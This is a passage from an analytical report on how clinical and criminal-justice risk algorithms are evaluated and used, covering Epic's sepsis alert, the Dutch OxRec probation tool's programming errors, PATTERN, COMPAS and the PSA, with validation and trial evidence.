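|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 2% | 60 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 4% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 2% | 43 |

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose 40 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 24 of them and 96 of the others. The PPV by patient is 24/120, or 20%. Now suppose the model scores patients every 15 minutes and each flagged patient's score stays above the threshold for ten hours, giving 40 high scores per patient. If those ten hours end at onset in the sepsis patients, only the last 16 of each one's high scores fall within four hours of it. The PPV by score is then (24 × 16)/(120 × 40), or 384/4,800, which is 8%. The real gap is wider because many alerts come much earlier.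 In Oregon, half of the correct alerts came more than ten hours before sepsis.

Counting by patient can also exaggerate how well a model ranks people. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction across 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals around Boston, which were running version 2 silently and without local training. Counting by prediction lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for each true one from 6 to 24.

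Tuttle and colleagues found that the usual way of measuring accuracy, counting by patient, can make a sepsis model look better than it is. For patients who develop sepsis, researchers take the highest score in the hours just before onset and ignore false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they take the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are short. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This test is harder because the model gets no credit for giving high scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. That may explain why their AUC is lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found by prediction over four hours.

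Whether to calculate PPV by patient or by prediction depends on what staff do with a high score. PPV by patient describes their work fairly well if a ward puts a flagged patient on a watch list once, but PPV by prediction describes it more closely if the software interrupts a nurse whenever the score is high.

Many hospitals reduce interruptions by muting the alert for some hours after it fires. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and it substantially cut the number of alerts in their simulation. In a simulation at Tufts, however, muting for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUC to 0.53. A false alarm soon after admission can silence the alert while sepsis sets in, so hospitals that mute alerts need to check how many true ones this suppresses.

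### Why version 1 stayed in use

Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025 Epic counted 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. Wong and colleagues report that by August 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. That was nearly three years after Epic released version 2 and four years after the Michigan test. The counts do not include organisations' reasons for keeping version 1, but the studies suggest some.

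Changing versions takes work. Before deciding whether to use version 2, Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston region, matched each of the model's inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters. It then ran the model silently for more than five months while Dutta and colleagues tested it. Hospitals that skip local training can use Epic's general version, as Tufts did in its silent test, but they must still find a threshold that suits their patients.

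A hospital that switched the alert off would also need another way to screen for sepsis. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients, and a federal quality measure tracks how American hospitals treat the condition. The older screening methods are not obviously better. In Colorado the existing warning score ranked patients less well than version 1, and Wong and colleagues state that version 2 outperforms the simple clinical scores that many hospitals use. But Kamran and colleagues' results imply that version 1 added almost nothing to what Michigan's doctors had already noticed.

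Outside pressure was weak. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that there is no central reporting requirement for poor care caused by faulty AI. Each hospital therefore had to discover the model's weakness itself or hear of it from researchers elsewhere, and Epic could answer those researchers by saying that their hospital used different settings.

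### Whether the alerts save lives

An alert with modest accuracy could still help if it made staff more watchful. In *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) compared patients at one hospital before and after it began screening with version 1, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. They called the result "hypothesis generating" and asked for more rigorous studies.

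Dutta and colleagues knew of no other study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes, and they think this result may be seriously biased. The hospital identified sepsis patients by billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die before the alert is introduced. Afterwards, staff also record 50 mild cases who would have survived anyway. There are still 20 deaths, but now among 150 patients, so the odds of death have fallen by 38% even though no lives were saved.

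Some evidence supports sepsis alerts in general. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that measured deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced an alert. Those studies covered many kinds of alert, so the result does not show that Epic's model reduced deaths. Wong and colleagues did not design their study of version 2 to measure its effect on deaths, and Dutta and colleagues tested it while doctors could not see the scores.

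Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials for predictive tools. Such a trial of the sepsis alert would have to count deaths among all patients on the wards it compared, because an alert changes which patients doctors test and treat, and therefore which ones are diagnosed with sepsis.

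## Reoffending scores with errors in them: Dutch probation and US federal prisons

Epic's first sepsis model did badly because of what its developers had trained it to predict, and nobody has suggested that the software miscalculated the score. The Dutch probation service's software, however, used the wrong formulas to calculate a reoffending score from 2018 to 2025, and staff used the results in their advice to prosecutors and judges. The errors came to light only when a government inspectorate read the program code. The US federal prison system also made errors in a reoffending score, but Congress had ordered a yearly review, and those errors were public within two and a half years.

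### What OxRec calculates

Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands. Before a trial or a release, a probation officer writes a report for the prosecutor, the judge or the prison service that estimates the risk that the defendant or prisoner will offend again and suggests conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. The officer first completes a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money and attitude, and then fills in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. In 2023 and 2024 officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year. In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which supervises the service, published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), in which it examined the tool.

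The Dutch version has thirteen inputs. Seven describe the person's circumstances: sex, age, marital status, schooling, work, income and a score for the neighbourhood. Three concern the criminal record (length of detention, a violent current offence, an earlier violent offence), and three concern alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. As in the heart disease equations, the software turns a weighted sum of the answers into a probability. In the scale for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the sum, which in a model of this type cuts the estimated rate of reoffending to about a quarter. Misusing drugs adds 0.4117, which raises the estimated rate by about half.

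The officer sees the chance of any new offence and the chance of a violent one, over one year and over two years, and a risk category for each type of offence.

| Outcome | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | under 30% | 30% to 50% | over 50% |
| Violent offence | under 10% | 10% to 30% | over 30% |

### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Researchers at Oxford, including Seena Fazel, built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service uses it on prisoners, but also on people with non-prison sentences and on suspects who have not been convicted.

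Unlike the hospitals that switched on Epic's alert, the Dutch probation service asked for an external validation before it adopted OxRec. The developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and it greatly overestimated how many of the Dutch group would reoffend. The developers corrected the overestimate by multiplying everyone's estimate by a constant, so that the average forecast matched the average outcome. They did not refit the weights, so the weight given to a drug problem or a job still comes from data on Swedish prisoners of twenty years ago.

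The Dutch service also defines 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the Swedish data. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they earned money for at least four hours' work a month, whereas the Dutch service counts volunteering and looking after children too. The developers thought these differences might have contributed to the lower AUC.

The original tool also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service left out migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids distinguishing people by ethnicity. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which is the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. The Dutch records lacked data on severe mental illness, so the formula treats everyone as free of it, and officers cannot enter a diagnosis even when they know of one.

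Both substitutions are reasonable when researchers want to know how a formula performs on a whole group, but they produce wrong estimates for individuals. The estimate for a man with a psychosis is too low by the full weight the developers gave to that illness. If an input has to be removed, the remedy is to refit all the weights without it, because each weight depends on the others. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018, but it did not.

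### Three errors in the program

Anyone who read the validation study closely could have found the weaknesses described so far, but no publication mentioned the programming errors. The inspectorate found them by comparing the service's code with the published formulas, and the version history showed that they had been there since 2018.

In the most serious error, the software applied OxRec's formula for prisoners to everybody else, and vice versa. It therefore overestimated the risk of people who were not in prison and underestimated that of prisoners.

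The first error masked a second. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, it applied the prisoners' formula to these people, which happened to be the right one. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The third error was in the scale for general reoffending, where the software gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a formula like the heart disease equations, this lowers a drug user's estimated risk from 40% to about 38%. The difference seldom matters, but it also lowers an estimate of 51% to 49%, which moves a person from high risk to medium.

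### How many people were in the wrong category

To measure the effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, and calculated each risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The two results never matched exactly. The software's estimates for general reoffending were too low in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some were wrong by more than 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average errors were about one point, because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less.

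| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

So the category was wrong in about 21% of the combinations for general reoffending and about 6% for violence. News reports and politicians wrongly repeated the 21% as a share of real cases. The simulation gave every combination the same weight. Half of the combinations describe women, for example, although most people on probation are men.

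The direction of the error is doubtful for the same reason. OxRec has four options for length of detention, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation counted each option equally, most of the people in it were long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated. Many of the service's real clients were not in prison, and the swap overstated their risk. The inspectorate found that a correct tool would usually have given higher estimates, but that may not hold for the people the service assessed.

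The 21% also combines programming errors with deliberate choices. In the same simulation, the inspectorate counted the missing inputs for migration and severe mental illness as errors. The justice ministry's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes the whole figure to faulty implementation. Fixing the software would have lowered the figure, but not to zero, because the service had left out migration background on purpose.

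The AUC of 0.68 does not reflect the programming errors either, because it comes from a test of the formula before the service began to use it. Dutch probation officers did not have the version that was tested until 2025 at the earliest, and nobody has measured the AUC of the scores they saw.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

One reason the service gave for using OxRec was that its officers rarely learn whether the people they assess reoffend. An algorithm based on thousands of outcomes was supposed to make up for that. But the same lack of feedback made it hard for officers to notice when the algorithm was wrong. A prisoner who should have scored 45% but got 38% was in the medium category either way, and nothing on the screen suggested an error.

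Officers also could not see the weights, so they could not trace a strange result to its cause. The tools the service uses for sexual offences do show the points for each answer.

The Dutch probation service did not look for the errors in its risk tools. It had no policy of revalidating them and too few software tests to detect a swapped formula. No person or committee was responsible for the tools, and the knowledge needed to check them was scattered over three organisations. Dutch privacy law required the service to assess the risks of any profiling algorithm, but its assessment covered the advisory process as a whole and did not mention algorithms.

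In a training podcast, the service's academy told officers not to set OxRec aside, because their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Professionals did better than that in the studies that compared experts with formulas. The academy also said that when OxRec rated the risk low and the officer thought it was medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was a point or two short of the next category and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. But in the simulation, the average error in that percentage was about five points.

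The one public warning came in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The service replied, in an article written with Fazel, that the Dutch version had no question about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the score selected on socio-economic status, not on race or origin. Neither explained why the neighbourhood could not stand in for ethnicity.

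The service had also defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it shifted the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the tool. The inspectorate argued that a score with so little effect cannot meet that condition. The service never compared OxRec with and without the two inputs. Such a comparison would have required someone to rerun the calculation and might have exposed the swapped formulas, although Van Dijck's criticism was not about them.

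### From warning to pause

The inspectorate began its investigation in January 2025 and in July told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings. They repaired the swap that autumn. The inspectorate delivered its final report in December. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public.

The pause therefore came seven months after the warning. At the rate of 2023 and 2024, officers would have produced about 25,000 more scores in that time, the first of them with the formulas still swapped. The report only tentatively supports a pause. It says it would be logical to repair the faults as soon as possible, and to halt the tool temporarily if repairs take long, but adds that the service expected a halt to be very harmful to its work. The inspectorate had not examined whether this was true.

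A member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using the tool sooner. The state secretary for justice answered that the change looked small but affected many employees, that new working arrangements had taken time, and that an earlier responsible pause had not been thought possible (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). According to an internal note to the previous state secretary, the service also paused the tool to spare its officers from having to answer for its use (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik*).

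The replacement was simple. Officers still complete the questionnaire and estimate the risk, and a colleague checks the result. Prosecutors, courts and the prison service agreed to this in advance. Nobody knows whether these estimates are better or worse than OxRec's, with or without its errors, because nobody has compared them on the same people.

The service has paused OxRec rather than retired it. It wants to use the tool again once it has made all the improvements, because it says OxRec makes advice more efficient and consistent. It has promised to verify the whole program first. The ministry told parliament to expect news in the autumn of 2026, but by early December there was no public sign of an update or that the tool was back in use.

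### The defence that the score only supports judgement

The service describes OxRec as a mirror. The officer forms a judgement, compares it with the score and may depart from the score if they give reasons. On this account, an error in the score does limited damage because a person always makes the assessment.

The inspectorate's evidence weakens that defence without refuting it. The officer's final category matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Some agreement would occur anyway, since both draw on the same facts. But the software showed officers the score immediately before prompting them for their verdict, and it copied the score into the report automatically. Five officers interviewed by the inspectorate said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it saved them some thinking and justifying, and that it sometimes decided doubtful cases. Other interviewees stressed that they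 still had to explain their assessment in full and could depart from the score. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history influenced the final verdict most, and that OxRec was the strongest influence on verdicts about violence.

The inspectorate also found the scores in 97 published court rulings, but the Netherlands publishes only some of its rulings. The inspectorate did not examine whether any judge would have decided differently.

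The ministry says it is impossible to find out, because advice rests on human judgement and nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have concluded from a different score. When another member of parliament asked whether anybody had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of the algorithm, the state secretary answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). Nobody had looked for such people, so the answer would have been the same if there had been many.

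The ministry is right that individual advice cannot be rerun, but the scores can be recalculated. If the service has enough data from its years of using OxRec to refit the tool, as the inspectorate believed, it can also identify the people whose category was wrong. It could start by reassessing those still serving a sentence or under supervision. American transplant hospitals made a similar search after the kidney formula changed.

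### Tools with correct software and little testing

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service uses three further tools, Static-99R, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007. The inspectorate found no errors in their programming, but the service has never tested them. Other researchers had validated Static-99R on Dutch offenders from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but had not checked its calibration. The service's files contained no Dutch validation of the other two.

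These tools also give officers a category without a percentage, and the categories cover different ranges from OxRec's. In Static-99R, high risk starts at 19.6%, while a general OxRec estimate of 25% counts as low risk. The thresholds need not match, because the tools forecast different offences, but an officer who sees only the categories cannot tell how much the thresholds differ. Officers agreed with these tools in 82% of cases, more often than with OxRec.

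The service did not pause the other tools, and the ministry said that the inspectorate's conclusions did not make a pause necessary. The service stopped using a tool that had been validated in the Netherlands but had faulty software, and kept using tools that had no software faults but had hardly been validated there. A programming error is easier to act on because everybody can agree that 0.512 is not 0.571, whereas a tool without validation may be good or bad.

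### PATTERN and the yearly review

In the United States, the First Step Act, passed in December 2018, required the Attorney General to create a system for assessing federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, to review and validate it every year, and to publish the results. The review must also compare reoffending across demographic groups among prisoners with the same classification, and the Attorney General must reduce unwarranted disparities as far as possible.

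The Justice Department released the tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), in July 2019. It awards points for facts such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison, and has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. The total places a prisoner in one of four categories: minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners earn credits by taking part in approved programmes, but usually only those rated minimum or low can use the credits to leave prison earlier.

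The department's second yearly review, published in December 2021, disclosed scoring errors that had put about 14,000 people in the wrong category. By then the department had prepared a corrected version. The review also found that PATTERN ranked prisoners reasonably well overall but predicted unevenly by race. Its general scales overestimated reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, while its violence scales underestimated it for some groups. In 2022 the department introduced version 1.3, whose new category boundaries let more prisoners qualify for early release. The reviews have continued.

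The errors in PATTERN were of the same general kind as those in OxRec and also affected thousands of people. But the department had to keep hiring researchers to examine PATTERN, and it had to publish their findings even when they were embarrassing. The Dutch service had paid for a good validation once and had no reason to examine OxRec again.

### Which checks find which errors

A yearly revalidation can miss programming errors. PATTERN predicts reoffending in the three years after release, so a 2021 review with a full three years of outcomes could include only people released by 2018, before the tool existed. Researchers had to calculate those people's scores from old records. If they use the published formula, they test the model but not the prison's software, unless someone compares their results with the prison's own scores.

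Even if the Dutch service had revalidated OxRec with the scores its officers saw, it might have missed the swap. If 50 of 100 prisoners and 30 of 100 other people reoffended, the swapped formulas would predict 30 and 50 respectively. The predicted and actual totals would both be 80, so the tool would look perfectly calibrated overall. Only checking each group separately would reveal that both forecasts were wrong by 20 percentage points. The AUC would fall, but analysts could easily attribute that to drift.

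| Fault | Test cases run through the software | Revalidation with recalculated scores | Revalidation with the scores staff saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Found at once | Missed | Found if each group is checked separately |
| Slightly wrong drug weight | Found at once | Missed | Probably too small to notice |
| Weights out of date | Missed | Found | Found, but hard to tell from a software fault |
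| Uneven prediction by race | Missed | Found if race is recorded | Found if race is recorded |

The check in the first column is by far the easiest. A tester makes up a few people, works out their risks by hand from the published formula, enters their details into the software and compares the results. The tester doesn't have to wait two or three years for outcomes, and the check could have exposed the swap before the first officer used OxRec in 2018. It works only if the formula is public, which OxRec's is and Epic's was not.

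American law goes furthest beyond Dutch practice in the last row. Federal prisons record race, and the statute requires the comparison. The Dutch service removed migration background from its tool to avoid discrimination, and does not ask about ethnicity when officers fill it in. To find out whether the neighbourhood score disadvantages people with a migration background, it would have to get that information elsewhere.

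## Bail and sentencing scores in American courts

Federal prison staff apply PATTERN to people already serving a sentence. State and county courts use other scores earlier, when a judge decides whether to release someone awaiting trial or what sentence to impose after a conviction. Most of these scores forecast moderately well, but many courts have kept them even though researchers found little or no improvement in crime or in the number of people in jail or prison after judges began to receive them.

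### What the judges receive

The best-known sentencing score is COMPAS, sold by equivant (formerly Northpointe). Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that more than a million people had been assessed with it since 1998. Staff fill in 137 items about each defendant, but equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them describe the person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The company publishes little about the formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites attempts to reconstruct it, which suggest a simple weighted sum. The judge sees a number from 1 to 10 and a risk category.

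A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with a COMPAS score in his file, and he appealed because he could not examine the formula. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), the court reasoned that he would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, but it urged caution in using the tool.

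The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a public formula for bail decisions. Staff take the inputs from criminal records and do not need to interview the defendant. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), an evaluation for Multnomah County, Oregon, lists the formula's points.

| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
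|---|---|---|
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 |
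| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 |

The totals convert to two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 21-year-old man with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year has 4 points for missing court, which puts him at 4 on that scale, and 7 points for a new arrest, which puts him at 5. At 23, with the same record, he would have 5 points for a new arrest, which would put him at 4. A separate count produces a yes-or-no flag for violence.

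Each county then combines the scores with its own policies to produce a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the usual choice is between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail, and a "signature bond", which costs nothing. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing there for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The court commissioner deciding bail called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

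Judges differ widely in how much they rely on risk scores. A survey in Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges' attitudes to using them at sentencing were "quite divided".

### How well the scores forecast

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools, with 597,665 participants, and rated the tools' performance as poor to moderate. AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82 overall, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. A review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail tools, including the PSA. Fazel helped build OxRec, so he is not a neutral judge of rival tools, but OxRec's own Dutch result falls within both ranges.

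Fazel and colleagues found that most of the sentencing studies did not report calibration or the rates of false positives and false negatives. A judge who reads "high risk" therefore often has no tested figure for how many people with that label reoffend.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS's predictions with those of more than 400 people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of real defendants, with seven facts such as age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* reports that the participants were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula with only two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions, did as well as COMPAS.

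The comparison with lay people overstates the accuracy of human judgement. Dressel and Farid gave the volunteers only relevant facts and told them after each guess whether it was right, which no judge learns so quickly. Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this feedback, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people in studies without it forecast considerably worse. The two-variable result is harder for courts to dismiss. Judges already know the defendant's age and record, so a score that adds no information beyond those two facts can help only by weighing them more consistently.

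The PSA has done no better in recent local tests. Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people in Multnomah County between June 2023 and December 2025. The share who missed court rose from 14.5% in the lowest group to 43.2% in the highest, so even there most people came to court. The AUC was 0.633 overall and 0.587 for people facing felony charges. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-court scale in decisions about services.

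### The fairness dispute of 2016

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk. If 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, the tool must label 75 high-risk, including 30 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 60%. If 30 of 100 people in the other group reoffend, it must label 25 high-risk, including 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 14%. Mathematicians and computer scientists soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool's scores cannot mean the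 same thing for both groups while its wrong-label rates are also equal, so no reprogramming of COMPAS could have satisfied both sides.

### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. It made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, unless the judge gave a reason for deciding otherwise. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases. Judges immediately changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over the following years judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention.

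Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail for people who scored below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who had almost the same risk, to test whether judges paid attention to the scores. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

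Judges did respond to the scores, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges gave high scorers more time and low scorers less. If this had locked up the more dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also used the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

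Stevenson and Doleac's best explanation concerns age. Young people reoffend most, so youth raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they regard young people as less to blame. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15 points. A judge who does not incarcerate a 19-year-old may understand the forecast but be pursuing a different aim. The scores' accuracy was also limited. Even a formula that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

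Virginia's guidelines used a separate score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for high scorers, but average sentences for sex offenders fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, since they could point to it if the person reoffended.

### The Dane County trial

Only one completed randomised trial has tested a risk score on real court decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab gave the PSA to the commissioner and the lawyers in a randomly chosen half of the county's first bail hearings. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the trial as the first of its kind. The final results came in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*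 by Danser, Greiner and colleagues.

The scores changed decisions modestly. Among people in the second-highest risk group for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. In the half with scores, 28% of defendants committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other half. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial gaps.

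Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the score made decisions more accurate. Random assignment gets around the selective labels problem in bail records. Suppose each half contains 100 people, and about the same number in each would offend if they got a signature bond. If 18 people offend after a signature bond in the half without scores and 14 in the half with them, the commissioner must have required bail from about four more of the would-be offenders in the half with scores. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many would-be offenders there were in total.

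In the 1,891 cases Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, showing commissioners the recommendation did not change their error rate. Their decisions matched it in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, mainly because it would have imposed more needless cash bail. Someone who thinks preventing one crime is worth many needless bail orders might still prefer to follow it every time. The trial covered only one county and could have missed a fall of two or three percentage points in new offences.

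Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. The other is that the choice of bail hardly matters. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but do neither on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could have improved few outcomes.

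### Who dropped the scores and who kept them

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted bail scores for years, withdrew its support. It argued that the tools use police and court data shaped by racial inequality and could not be part of a fair system. The evidence on race is mixed. The Virginia study found that racial gaps did not change statewide but widened in the courts that relied on the score most. There was stronger evidence that the scores did not reduce crime or incarceration, but the institute did not withdraw for that reason.

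That November, about 56% of California voters rejected a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The bail industry had collected enough signatures to force the referendum, and some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they distrusted the scores. The vote blocked only the plan to abolish cash bail, so courts kept both cash bail and their scores.

Another California law, passed in 2019, requires agencies that use a bail score to validate it at least every three years, including a check for bias, and to publish its inputs and weights. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and validation tests the score's forecasts but not whether using the score helps. Lovins and Magnuson say that their validation leaves out the effects of the court's decisions. A county using a score like Dane County's could therefore pass every review.

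Without waiting for the trial's results, Dane County announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. The findings led to no decision. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* summarised them accurately but still described the PSA as a tool in use. The council had been short of staff for more than a year, and its committee on bail reform could not meet. In 2026 the county joined a national project for planning pretrial reforms (WisPolitics, *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*).

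Multnomah County adopted the PSA in June 2023, after the Kentucky and Virginia findings were public. Its previous tool required an interview with each defendant, and staff could not interview everyone. The PSA needs only records. Officials left the violence flag out of the judges' reports because other places had found it unreliable. Judges use the other scores to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whom to detain.

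### The case for keeping the scores

Supporters compare the scores with cash bail, which releases people based on whether they can pay. When bail is set at $500, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail, even if they are more likely to return to court than someone who can. By that comparison, a score with an AUC of 0.63 is an improvement.

Some places released more people after they adopted the PSA. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, did so with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed other policies at the same time, and the PSA replaced an earlier score, so the result is better evidence for the combined changes than for the formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found lower incarceration and slightly less reoffending where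 courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

There is also good evidence that judges make mistakes a formula could correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where cases go to stricter or more lenient judges roughly at random. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. In a simulation, a machine-learning model cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Ashesh Rambachan, using the same data, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors.

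These gains depend on a better model than the PSA and on judges following it. If a court adopted such a model only as advice, the experience of Kentucky and Virginia suggests that much of the benefit would disappear. Requiring judges to follow the model would stop them from being lenient with young defendants or acting on facts missing from the record. In a study of 62 judges described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used such facts well.

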